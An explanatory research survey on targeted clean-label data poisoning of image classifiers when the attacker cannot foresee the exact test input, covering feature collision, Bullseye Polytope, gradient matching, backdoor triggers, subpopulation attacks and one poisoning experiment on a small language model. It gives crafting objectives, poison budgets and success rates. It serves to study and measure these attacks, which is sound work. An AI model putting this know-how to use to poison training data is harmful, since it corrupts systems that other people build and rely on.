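# Targeted data poisoning when the attacker cannot foresee the exact test input

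## What targeted poisoning is, and what changes when the test input is unknown

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds some of the examples that someone else will train the model on, but never touches the finished model. In targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give one wrong answer of their choosing and otherwise behave normally, so that the usual accuracy checks don't detect the attack. Tampering with the data can be easy because developers collect much of it from the public web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an earlier finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the web-scale dataset LAION-400M by buying expired internet domains that the dataset still listed.

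Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to call one particular car a frog. The car is the *target* and "frog" is the *adversarial class*. Any input that shows the target, such as one photograph of the car, is a *variant*. The difficulty of the attack depends on the distinction between the target and its variants. Most studies craft the poisoned data against one photograph and test the model on that same photograph, whereas a camera in the street will take a new one.

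### How an altered training image changes the answer

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the training labels. Most of the network's layers turn an image into a *feature vector*, the list of numbers that represents the image just before the final decision. The last layer draws boundaries that separate these vectors into classes. Images with similar content tend to have feature vectors that are close together, even when their pixels differ a lot.

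In *training from scratch*, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts all of them. In *fine-tuning*, the developer adapts a network already trained for another task, in the simplest case by freezing the earlier layers and retraining only the last one. Freezing the earlier layers helps an attacker who has a copy of them, because the attacker can compute in advance the feature vector that any image will have in the victim's model.

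A *poison* is a training example that the attacker has altered or added. The *poison budget* is the number of poisons the attacker may use, or their share of the training set, and in most studies it is 1% or less. The *perturbation bound*, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel of a poison image. Common bounds are 8 and 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. A human inspector would still label a frog picture with changes this small as a frog, which makes it a *clean-label poison*. If poisons didn't need correct labels, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could add the photograph of the car to the training set with the label "frog".

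*Feature collision*, the method of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, is the easiest way to see how a correctly labelled image can do harm. Take a photograph t of the car and an ordinary picture b of a frog. The attacker looks for an image p that stays close to b in its pixels and close to t in its feature vector, by minimising

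‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where φ gives the feature vector of an image and β sets how much the frog-like appearance counts. A person who sees p labels it "frog". When the developer retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes swings round until p lies on the frog side, and the photograph of the car, whose feature vector sits next to that of p, goes over with it.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a frozen network with a new last layer for telling dogs from fish. One poison among 1,801 training images was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target image, and a bound of ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale gave the same result. They caution against expecting 100% success in general, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image. When they let all the layers of another network train, a single poison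 no longer worked. The early layers changed until the poison's feature vector was back among those of the frog images and away from the target's. About 50 poisons, each with the target image superimposed as a watermark, raised the success rate to at most 60%.

The target appears in the formula only as φ(t), the feature vector of one photograph. A second photograph of the same car, taken from behind or at dusk, has a different feature vector. The formula does not ensure that this vector falls on the frog side of the new boundary, though it may if it is close enough to φ(t).

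The attacker needs a network to compute any of this. An attacker without access to the victim's model uses a *surrogate model* and hopes the poisons will also work on the victim's. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that poisons can become much less effective when transferred this way, so they study an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training scheme.

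### The standard goal and the harder one

Stated in full, the standard attack is an optimisation at two levels. Let S′ be the training set after the attacker has added changes δ₁, …, δₖ to k of its images. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for an input x, let a be the adversarial class, and let ℓ be the loss. An attacker who knows the exact test input x chooses the changes, none of them above ε in any pixel, so as to

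minimise ℓ( f(x; θ′), a ), where θ′ = the weights that minimise the training loss on S′.

The inner level is the victim's own training, which the attacker can influence only through the k images. In principle, each candidate set of changes requires a new training run. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) explains that an exact solution is out of reach for deep networks because it would require differentiating through the entire run. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts, such as feature collision. Another, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target's feature vector with several poisons, and a third, gradient matching, is the method of *Witches' Brew* and looks for poisons that change the weights during training much as training on the mislabelled target would.

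Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, replace the single input x with a distribution V of variants: in the running example, all the photographs in which the car might turn up, from any side and in any light. The attacker now wants to

minimise the average of ℓ( f(x; θ′), a ) over x drawn from V,

with the same inner level and the same limits on the changes. Nobody can compute this average, because nobody has all the photographs. The attacker has m *known variants* and minimises the mean loss over those. When m is greater than one this is *multi-view crafting*, a single set of poisons optimised against several variants at once. The experimenter then counts success on *unseen variants*, which the attacker did not have. The *success rate* is the share of tested variants or trials in which the model gives the attacker's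 chosen output, so a car that the model takes for a truck does not count. The formal definition that Chen and colleagues give has success measured on known and unseen variants together, which would flatter an attack if the known ones made up much of the total, but in their experiments they keep the known photographs out of the test.

The averaged goal is harder for two reasons. The same k small changes have to move the model's answer across a range of feature vectors, and the attacker has to work out those changes from only m examples. The second is a generalisation problem, because the poisons can fit the known photographs too closely, much as a model can memorise its training set.

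Some of the best-known scenarios for targeted poisoning involve the harder case, in which the exact test input is unknown. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that misidentifies one chosen person. When the attacker crafts the poisons, neither the scan of the bag nor the camera's picture of the person exists yet. In their main experiments, though, both groups attack a fixed image that the attacker has from the start.

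An early experiment attacked many photographs of one subject at once, though all of them were known in advance. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a statistical tool that estimates how a small change to a training example would shift a model's predictions. They edited one of 1,800 training images to raise the average loss over 30 photographs of one dog in various poses and settings, and the retrained model got 16 of the 30 wrong. When they made a separate edit for each test image, editing one training image changed the prediction for 57% of 591 test images, so the averaged attack did not do much worse. This is good evidence that one imperceptible edit can affect many pictures of the same animal. It doesn't show how often the edit would work on a new picture of the dog, because the attack was tested on the same 30 photographs it was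 optimized for.

### Backdoors and other neighbouring attacks

A *backdoor* also begins with altered training data, but the attacker then changes the test input as well. The model learns from the poisons to associate a pattern, the *trigger*, with a class, and later assigns that class to any input that carries the trigger. In a very simple example from *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the experimenters stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square into the corner of some training images, gave all of those images the same wrong label, and then stamped the square on test images to see whether the model would assign that label to them too.

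A backdoor attack avoids the problem of the unknown input because the attacker adds the same trigger to every picture. The model only has to learn to respond to that trigger, whatever else the picture shows. Han and colleagues tested attacks on undefended models using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with 500 poisons for each attack. Four clean-label backdoors made the models assign the attacker's class to 90% to 94% of 9,000 test images that carried the trigger. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials, depending on the perturbation bound, but each trial targeted only one image.

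The attacker needs access at test time, because someone has to put the pattern on the car, or into the image file, before the model receives it. Geiping and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, in which the attacker needs more power over the test data but need not know the target images. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists sunglasses and earrings that researchers used as physical triggers against face recognition. An owner who wants their own car misread could likewise stick something on it, but an attacker who wants a stranger's car misread does not have that option. Neither does the retailer in an example from Shafahi and colleagues, who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's email but cannot edit what the competitor writes.

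Two other attacks are easier to tell apart from targeted poisoning. An *availability attack* lowers the model's accuracy on everything, and NIST notes that developers can usually detect it from their standard performance measures. A *group attack*, which NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, aims at every member of a category, such as all sports cars rather than one particular car. It too has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen, which generally vary more than photographs of a single object do.

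### Results on the crafting input

Researchers still commonly test an attack on the same input they used to craft it. Han and colleagues (2026) define a targeted attack as one aimed at exactly one test example, and count it as successful if the model misclassifies that image. By this measure, on CIFAR-10 without a defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials and feature collision in 15% to 35%. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) also assumes a single fixed test point, for an attacker who can only change training labels.

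Even when the attacker knows the test input, success varies widely from image to image. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, using each of the nine other classes as the adversarial class, and trained eight models for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of the runs. Studies of how far success falls on unseen variants therefore start from a very uneven baseline, and a study with only a handful of targets could easily have drawn easy or hard ones.

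*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that uses Koh and Liang's influence functions, with approximations that scale to larger models. The researchers trained a small network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Each attack aimed to make the model assign one test image, the probe, to a chosen class. The researchers picked the 100 training images that they estimated would help most if altered and changed their pixels in 50 small steps, under a bound of ε = 1.0 for which the paper gives no pixel scale. They then returned to the network saved after nine epochs and repeated the tenth with the altered images. They did this for every combination of 200 probes and ten classes, 2,000 attacks in total. The probability of the chosen class rose in every attack, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of attacks in which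 it was the model's top answer rose from 10% to 37.35%.

The starting success rate of 10% is an artefact of the design. Each probe was paired with all ten classes, including the one the model already predicted, so 200 of the 2,000 attacks had succeeded before they began. In the other 1,800, the researchers changed the model's answer 547 times, a success rate of about 30%. The effect shrank when they retrained for more than one epoch, which matters because a real victim would normally train on the poisoned data from the beginning.

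All of these figures are for the probe itself. Rosser and colleagues also test whether poisons crafted on one network architecture work on another, but they keep the same picture. Their language experiments come nearer to the averaged goal. In one, they altered 100 children's stories so that a small language model would prefer one animal word to another, such as "cat" to "bee", optimising over many passages that contained the original word. They scored the retrained model on those same passages, and even then the chosen word overtook the original in only about 0.1% of places. Their experiment with a simple letter-shifting cipher also tests the model on the examples used to craft the poisons. The paper never tests a model on a second photograph of a probe or a passage withheld from the attacker, so it is unknown how much of the 30% would remain if the camera angle changed.

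## Aiming at the average of several views: the rotating cars experiment

In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) crafted poisons against up to ten photographs of a car, then counted how often the victim's model classified other photographs of the same car as a frog. Most studies leave out this test. The researchers describe their work as the first attempt at a clean-label attack that works on unseen images of its target. Their method averages the feature vectors of the known photographs and aims the poisons at that average. It builds on an earlier attack, Convex Polytope, which was instead designed to make poisons transfer from a surrogate model to the victim's.

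### Surrounding the target with poisons

Feature collision makes a poison whose feature vector nearly matches the target's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found two faults with this. Visible traces of the target tend to appear in the poison, such as the tail of a fish in a picture of a hook. Different networks also compute different feature vectors for the same image, so a poison close to the target in the attacker's surrogate model may be far from it in the victim's.

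Their Convex Polytope attack places several poisons around the target. It works because the last layer of an image classifier is linear. Suppose the retrained layer classifies all k poisons as frogs. For any other class, say "car", the frog score minus the car score is a linear function of the feature vector plus a constant, and it is positive at every poison. At any weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, the score difference is the same weighted average of positive numbers, so it is positive too. The last layer must therefore classify every such point as a frog. These points form the convex polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains all the poisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target's feature vector lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier classifies all the poisons as frogs but not the target.

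The attacker looks for poisons p₁, …, pₖ and weights c that minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

where i runs over the surrogate models, j runs over the poisons, and φᵢ gives the feature vector of an image in model i. In each model the weights cᵢⱼ are at least zero and add up to one, and no pixel of a poison may change by more than ε. The division stops a model with large feature vectors from dominating the sum. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current poisons, moves the poisons one small step to lower the sum, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats.

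### Moving the target to the centre

The sum reaches zero as soon as the target's feature vector is anywhere in the polytope, including on its surface, and moving it further in does not lower the sum. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Convex Polytope therefore often leaves the target close to the surface, where a small difference between the surrogate's feature space and the victim's can put it outside. The weights were correspondingly uneven. With five poisons, some contributed very little, and the average entropy of the weights (a measure of how even they are) settled at about 1.70, against 2.32 for five equal weights.

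Bullseye Polytope sets every weight to 1/k in advance, which leaves the attacker to minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

over the poisons alone, with the same limit on pixel changes. The average of the poisons' feature vectors now has to match the target's, so the target sits at their centre of mass. Any one poison can still be far away as long as the others balance it. The attack is also much faster, because the search for weights took up most of the computing time. Crafting five poisons for one target took 47 minutes on average, against 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope with the same number of steps.

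Aghakhani and colleagues checked whether the improvement came simply from fixing the weights, regardless of where that put the target. They tried nine other sets of fixed weights, and the most uneven set gave 90% of the weight to a single poison. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on network architectures that the attacker didn't have. This is fairly good evidence that the target's central position matters.

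But the guarantee covers only points inside the polytope. Five points span at most four dimensions, while a feature vector typically has hundreds, so the vector of a new photograph will almost never fall exactly inside. The attack succeeds on that photograph only if the region that the victim's model labels "frog" extends far enough beyond the polytope to include its vector. When they compare their method with feature collision, Zhu and colleagues make the related point that if the classifier tolerates an error of up to some distance ρ, the space within ρ of a whole polytope is larger than the space within ρ of one poison.

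### Several photographs, one point to aim at

For m known views t₁, …, tₘ of the same car, the attacker computes the mean feature vector in each surrogate model,

νᵢ = (1/m) Σₗ φᵢ(tₗ)

where l runs over the known views, and puts νᵢ in the place of φᵢ(t) in the Bullseye objective. The number of poisons stays the same. Aghakhani and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. A well-trained network should give photographs of one object similar feature vectors, and the mean should preserve what those vectors have in common.

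Here the attacker takes a shortcut by averaging the known views and attacking the resulting point, whereas the goal in the previous section averages the *loss* over those views. The objective contains no term for the distance between that point and any individual view. If the car looks very different from directly behind, the poisons can fit the mean perfectly and still have no effect on the rear view.

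### The experiment and its results

The Multi-View Car dataset contains photographs of 20 cars, each rotating through 360 degrees, with a picture every 3 to 4 degrees. The researchers shrank the pictures from 376 × 250 pixels to 32 × 32 to match the CIFAR-10 images on which they had trained their networks. Before any poisoning, the networks recognised 14 of the 20 cars with over 90% accuracy. The researchers attacked only those 14, because the other six would have been easier to push into an error and would have made the attack look more effective. They chose "frog" as the adversarial class because the networks mostly mistook misclassified cars for ships, so an ordinary mistake would rarely count as a success.

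The attacker knew 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 views, evenly spaced around the car, so five views were 72 degrees apart and ten were 36. The attacker always used five poisons. The perturbation bound was ε = 0.1 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale, roughly three times the common bound of 8.

The researchers attacked victims who fine-tuned either the last layer alone (*linear transfer learning*) or every layer (*end-to-end transfer learning*). For end-to-end transfer learning, the attacker applies the objective at several layers at once. For linear transfer learning, the attacker had 18 surrogate models, three of each of six architectures. Six of the eight victim networks used these architectures, one each, but were trained from different random starting weights. The other two used architectures that the attacker lacked. The results therefore reflect transfer to both new photographs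 and new networks.

The paper is not entirely clear about which data the victim fine-tunes on. It carries over the settings of the single-view experiments, where the victim fine-tunes on 500 CIFAR-10 images, but it also describes the victim as fine-tuning on the car dataset. The difference could matter, since correctly labelled photographs of similar cars would counteract the poisons.

In linear transfer learning, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of unseen photographs with five known views, over 16 percentage points more than with one (about 33%). In end-to-end transfer learning, five views gained 12 points over one, using a slower version of the attack that averages the poisons' feature vectors over three random draws of each surrogate. With five known views, Bullseye Polytope ran 59 times as fast as Convex Polytope and its success rate was 14 points higher, so centring the target helped nearly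 as much as four extra photographs did in linear transfer learning.

It is harder to establish how much success the attacker loses by not knowing the exact photograph. The best comparison for the linear case comes from another experiment in the same paper, which attacked known CIFAR-10 images for every pair of classes. The attack made networks classify automobiles as frogs in 20 of 40 trials, but those trials cover only five images, each tested on eight networks, and a rate based on five images can be far off. For frogs that the attacker wanted classified as ships, the same table shows 35 successes in 40, whereas a run with 50 images succeeded only 47.25% of the time. If the 20-in-40 rate for automobiles is accurate, an attacker with one known view loses about 17 points on new views, and an attacker with five known views loses almost none.

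For end-to-end transfer learning, the paper reports a 51% success rate with one known view, compared with 34% for Convex Polytope. It doesn't specify whether these figures are for the known photograph or for unseen ones. They are probably for the known one, because the axis on the plots for unseen angles ends at 40%. If so, the success rate was at least 11 points lower at unseen angles.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried both five and ten known views but state their main result for five. The results for ten appear only in the plots, not as numbers in the text. In the linear case, the plot's axis ends at 60%, so the five extra photographs can have raised the result by at most about ten points from 49.56%.

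### Why extra views help less and less

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not from the paper, makes such diminishing returns plausible. We can write the feature vector of each view as μ + e, where μ is the car's true average over all views and e is that view's deviation from it. We assume that the deviations are independent, average to zero and have an expected squared length of σ².

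If the attacker aims at one view, μ + e₁, a new view μ + e lies at a distance of ‖e − e₁‖ from it. The cross term in the square vanishes on average, which leaves an expected squared distance of σ² + σ² = 2σ². If the attacker aims at the mean of m views, the scatters partly cancel and the mean has an expected squared error of only σ²/m. A new view then lies at an expected squared distance of

σ² + σ²/m = σ²(1 + 1/m).

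The expected squared distance is 1.5σ² for two views, 1.2σ² for five and 1.1σ² for ten. It stays above σ² however many views the attacker averages, because σ² comes from the scatter of the new photograph, which doesn't exist yet. Five views achieve 80% of the possible reduction. If the success rate rose in proportion to the fall in squared distance, a gain of 16 percentage points from the first five views would leave only about 2 more for the next five.

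The real experiment departs from these assumptions in ways that could change the numbers considerably. The known views were evenly spaced, which usually gives a better estimate of the mean than choosing them at random. In the extreme case where the feature vector traces a perfect circle as the car turns, two opposite views would average to the exact centre, and eight more would not improve the estimate.

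Views may also form clusters, with side views in one part of the feature space and front and rear views in another. The mean then falls between the clusters, where there may be no photographs at all. An attacker who aimed there might fail on every view, even if aiming at the side views alone might have succeeded on all of those. Keeping the known views separate would then be better than averaging them. It would also let the attacker benefit from nearness in angle. With ten evenly spaced views, every new photograph is within 18 degrees of a known one, but averaging them discards this information.

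Finally, distance is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, which is for the victim's model to classify the photograph as a frog. The model does so whenever the photograph's feature vector is on the frog side of a set of flat boundaries, however far it is from the mean. A view far from the mean can still be classified as a frog if its displacement doesn't take it across a boundary, while a closer view can fall on the wrong side. The floor of σ² therefore constrains distance but does not by itself cap the success rate.

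### The number of poisons and the victim's training

Extra photographs don't use up any of the attacker's poison budget. The attacker can instead use more poisons, and Aghakhani and colleagues measured the effect of this with one known target image, in linear transfer learning. Three poisons succeeded in 28% of trials, five in 42.5%, seven in 49.5% and ten in 57.75%. Going from five poisons to ten raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points, close to the gain from using five known views instead of one in the car experiment. They report the same trend for several known views but don't give the figures.

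The victim's fine-tuning set had only 500 images, 50 in each class, so just ten poisons made up 2% of the set and a fifth of their own class. The model's accuracy on ordinary test images fell only slightly, from 91.92% with three poisons to 91.60% with ten.

Adding poisons did not, in general, help the attacker centre the target more accurately. The researchers trace most failures to correctly labelled images of the target's own class with feature vectors very close to the target's. These images hold the boundary in place, and the retrained model even assigns some of the poisons to the target's true class. With more poisons, the attacker has a better chance of outnumbering those images near the target. Additional known views don't address this problem because they change where the attacker aims the poisons, not how many there are.

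All the car results also depend on a victim who starts from a trained network. In a benchmark by other researchers, which Aghakhani and colleagues summarise and extend, the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 2.33% of trials, even though the attacker knew the exact test image, while gradient matching succeeded in 26%. Aghakhani and colleagues had expected a drop because the feature space keeps changing during training from scratch. On TinyImageNet, which has larger images, Bullseye Polytope outperformed gradient matching, 44% to 32%. However, this result comes from a single victim architecture, and the paper offers little explanation beyond the images' higher dimension.

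The same benchmark shows how much the attack relies on good surrogates. It gave the attacker one network instead of 18. The attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used that same network, frozen, but in at most 10% when the victim's network had other weights. The 49.56% success rate for unseen views of a car therefore depends a good deal on a large collection of surrogates and a loose perturbation bound. Chen and colleagues later gave their attacker ten views of each of the same cars, but built their method on gradient matching.

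## One poison budget shared among several targets

In the car experiment, the attacker used five poisons to target either one photograph or the average of ten, all of the same car. The same number of poisons must affect a wider range of inputs when the target is several separate images, a group such as a bird species, or every input the model receives. The most useful evidence comes from gradient matching, the attack Geiping and colleagues designed for victims who train from scratch.

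### How gradient matching works

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight in the network, giving the rate at which the loss on an example rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, so the loss falls. A clean-label attacker can't add the target photograph t to the training set with the adversarial class a as its label, but can look for poisons p₁, …, pₖ that push the weights in nearly the same way as that example would:

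∇ℓ( f(t; θ), a ) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ℓ( f(pⱼ; θ), a )

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights θ. The poisons are altered pictures from class a, so the label a is correct for them and wrong only for t.

This condition would have to hold at every θ that the victim's training passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider that infeasible, because the size of the gradients changes so much during training, and they match only the direction. Let h be the target's gradient and G the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker minimises

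1 − ⟨h, G⟩ / ( ‖h‖ ‖G‖ )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between h and G. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision compares only feature vectors.

If the victim takes a small step of size η against G, the loss on the mislabelled target changes by about −η⟨h, G⟩, which is −η‖h‖‖G‖ times the cosine, so any positive cosine lowers the loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above some positive constant and the steps are small enough, the target's loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. The assumption about the cosine is doubtful, because the attacker optimises it at only one setting of the weights. When they measured it during real training runs, the average cosine stayed positive with the poisons in the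 data, but not without them.

To craft the poisons, the attacker trains a network on clean data, freezes its weights and picks k training images from the adversarial class. The search starts by adding random changes within ε to these images. In each of 250 steps, the attacker randomly shifts, crops or mirrors the poisons, computes the cosine, adjusts the pixels to raise it and trims any change that exceeds ε. The attacker runs the search from eight random starts and keeps the poisons with the highest cosine.

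The attack includes random shifts because victims commonly alter their training images in the same way, a practice known as data augmentation. Against such a victim, with a budget of 1% and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, the attack succeeded in 91.25% of trials with the shifts and 32.5% without them. Cutting the search to 50 steps reduced success to 40%.

### Up to 16 target images at once

With T targets, the attacker adds up their losses, so the poisons must match the combined gradient. Geiping and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and ε = 16. They drew the targets at random, so the images in a set had little in common except their class. A 1% budget is 500 poisons.

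| Target images | Poison budget | Budget per target | Success rate (± standard error) | Average number of targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90.00% (± 4.74) | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 95.00% (± 4.87) | 0.95 |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 90.00% (± 6.71) | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 65.00% (± 7.16) | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25% | 36.25% (± 4.50) | 1.45 |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 65.00% (± 5.12) | 2.60 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.5% | 46.25% (± 6.19) | 1.85 |
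| 5 | 5% | 1% | 44.00% (± 5.40) | 2.20 |
| 6 | 6% | 1% | 30.83% (± 5.92) | 1.85 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.5% | 25.62% (± 3.59) | 2.05 |
| 16 | 4% | 0.25% | 18.12% (± 2.86) | 2.90 |

At a budget of 1%, going from one target to four cuts the success rate from 90% to about 36%. At a budget of 4%, the rate falls from 95% for one target to 18% for 16 targets. The attacker causes more errors in total with more targets, but even in the best case the model gets only about three of the 16 wrong in the intended way.

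Spreading the poisons more thinly explains only part of the fall in success. With one, four, five and six targets, the attacker had budgets of 1%, 4%, 5% and 6%, or 500 poisons per target. Success still dropped from 90% to 65%, 44% and 31%, so the targets must interfere with one another. Attacks on four targets also succeeded less often with a 6% budget than with a 4% budget, which Geiping and colleagues don't explain. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so it may be partly chance.

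All of these rates are for the images that the attacker used to craft the poisons. They measure how well several targets can share a set of poisons, but not how well the attack works on unseen variants.

### Why similar targets can share poisons

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not from the paper, shows how much should depend on the similarity of the targets. Suppose the T target gradients g₁, …, g_T all have length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is ρ. Let ḡ be their mean. The inner product of any gᵢ with ḡ is an average of T terms, one of which is gᵢ with itself and equals 1, while the other T − 1 equal ρ. It is therefore (1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T. The squared length of ḡ is the average of these inner products, so it is the same number. Dividing the inner product by the length of ḡ gives

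cos(gᵢ, ḡ) = √( (1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T )

No other direction has a higher average cosine with the targets, because for any unit vector u that average is ⟨ḡ, u⟩, which cannot exceed the length of ḡ.

For targets with nothing in common, ρ = 0, and the cosine is about 0.71 with two targets, 0.5 with four and 0.25 with 16. At ρ = 0.5, it is still about 0.73 with 16 targets, and it never falls below 0.70 however many the attacker adds. For poison gradients of a given total length, a training step would therefore lower the loss on each of 16 unrelated targets by a quarter as much as it would for a single target. At ρ = 0.5, the reduction for each target would be almost three quarters as much as for a single target, so similar variants can share poisons more effectively than unrelated targets can.

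The calculation is too optimistic for unrelated targets. If the total length of the poisons' gradients grew in proportion to their number, a budget four times as large would make up for a cosine of 0.25. An attack on 16 unrelated images with a 4% budget would then do about as well as an attack on one image with a 1% budget, which succeeded 90% of the time. The 16-image attack actually succeeded 18% of the time. Real target gradients differ in length, so their mean leans towards the longest ones. The pixel changes may also be too small to turn the poisons' gradients fully towards a direction that mixes 16 images. Each target probably also has its own correctly labelled neighbours, which the poisons have to outweigh.

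### Clustered images compared with arbitrary ones

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested whether similar targets are easier to attack together. They ran gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and ε = 16, and each attack targeted 30 images from a single class. In 24 attacks, the images belonged to one cluster, meaning that a clean model gave them similar feature vectors, and in another 24 they were random members of the class. The researchers trained eight victim models for each attack.

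The victims misclassified 13.4% of the clustered targets and 7.2% of the random ones. In the ten most effective attacks of each kind, the figures were 26.4% and 11.4%.

This agrees with the geometry, but the whole advantage of clustered targets comes from a minority of clusters, including one in which the victims misclassified 95.1% of the images. Without the ten best attacks in each group, the remaining 14 in each succeeded on about 4% of their targets, whether clustered or random.

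Those clusters may simply have been easy to attack. Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded 93.83% of the time on images that clean models often get wrong during training. On images that clean models classify reliably, the success rate fell as low as 47.28% for some adversarial classes. A cluster near the edge of its class could consist almost entirely of easy targets, while a random set would contain a mixture. Jagielski and colleagues didn't measure the cosines between the target gradients, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

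They also repeated the comparison using Koh and Liang's influence-function attack, with one poison against 30 photographs of dogs. In the five most successful attacks of each kind, victim models misclassified 60% of clustered photographs and 24% of random ones. This agrees with the earlier result but is weaker evidence, because there were only ten sets of each kind.

### Attacking every member of a group

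In those comparisons, the attacker had a list of images. Jagielski and colleagues' main attack instead targets a whole group, or *subpopulation*. They measure *target damage*, the increase in the error rate on members of the group that the attacker never had. Any wrong answer counts, so target damage is a looser standard than the success rate.

The attacker can define a group in two ways. *FeatureMatch* uses annotations, such as the age bracket and race recorded for each photograph in a collection of faces. For *ClusterMatch*, which needs no annotations, the attacker trains a network on separate data of the same kind as the victim's, computes the feature vectors, compresses each one to ten numbers, sorts them into 100 clusters with a standard algorithm and picks a cluster to target. In the five worst-hit groups, the attack did 32.7 percentage points of damage when the clusters were based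 on the network's last layer and 18.7 when they were based on raw pixels.

To make the poisons, the attacker takes members of the group from the separate data and adds them to the training set with a single wrong label. This is *label flipping*, and anyone who looked at the pictures would see that the labels were wrong. Jagielski and colleagues also try optimising the pixels, requiring only that the values stay between 0 and 255. None of these poisons has to meet the limits of a clean-label attack, so the damage figures are not directly comparable with the success rates above.

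The *poisoning rate* α is the number of poisons divided by the size of the group. The table gives the average damage, in percentage points, from label flipping in the five worst-hit ClusterMatch groups.

| Data and victim model | Average group size | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network from scratch | 121 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large network, all layers fine-tuned | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
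| Faces, last layer retrained | 48 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Faces, all layers fine-tuned | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews, last layers fine-tuned | 171 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Film reviews, all layers fine-tuned | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Census records, small network | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

In the large CIFAR-10 network, about 181 poisons, or 0.7% of the training set, caused 61.6 points of damage to unseen members of the group. The error rate on everything else rose by only 1.3 points. But these figures are for the five worst-hit groups, which the researchers identified after running the attacks, so an attacker with one group in mind should expect less damage. The result also depends on knowing the victim's architecture. When the attacker formed the clusters with a different network, the damage fell to 15.7 points.

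Groups that people would recognise are harder to attack than clusters in feature space. On faces, with only the last layer retrained and α = 2, FeatureMatch caused 19.2 points of damage in the five worst-hit groups, against 33.5 for ClusterMatch. This limitation matters because an attacker is more likely to care about a recognisable group. The damage can still be serious. In the census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2.

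Optimising the pixels helped only against the simpler models. With α = 1 and ten groups of faces, influence functions raised the average damage from 8.4 to 38.6 points when the victim retrained the last layer, but each attack took about 5.4 hours to compute. A faster approximation took 40 seconds and reached 15.5 points. When the victim fine-tuned all the layers, the fast version did worse than plain label flipping, and the full version was too slow to run.

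Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, explain why the damage extends to unseen members. They call a model locally dependent if its answer for one member of a group is closely tied to its answers for the others. In the extreme case, the model gives the whole group whichever label is most common among its training examples. Once the attacker controls more than half of those labels, the model gets every member wrong, including those the attacker has never seen. Real networks are less extreme. Even at α = 2, no group that Jagielski and colleagues attacked fell to zero accuracy. Gupta and colleagues argue that larger models memorise small groups more readily and so depend more on local examples. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, they found that larger models were markedly more vulnerable, as in the table.

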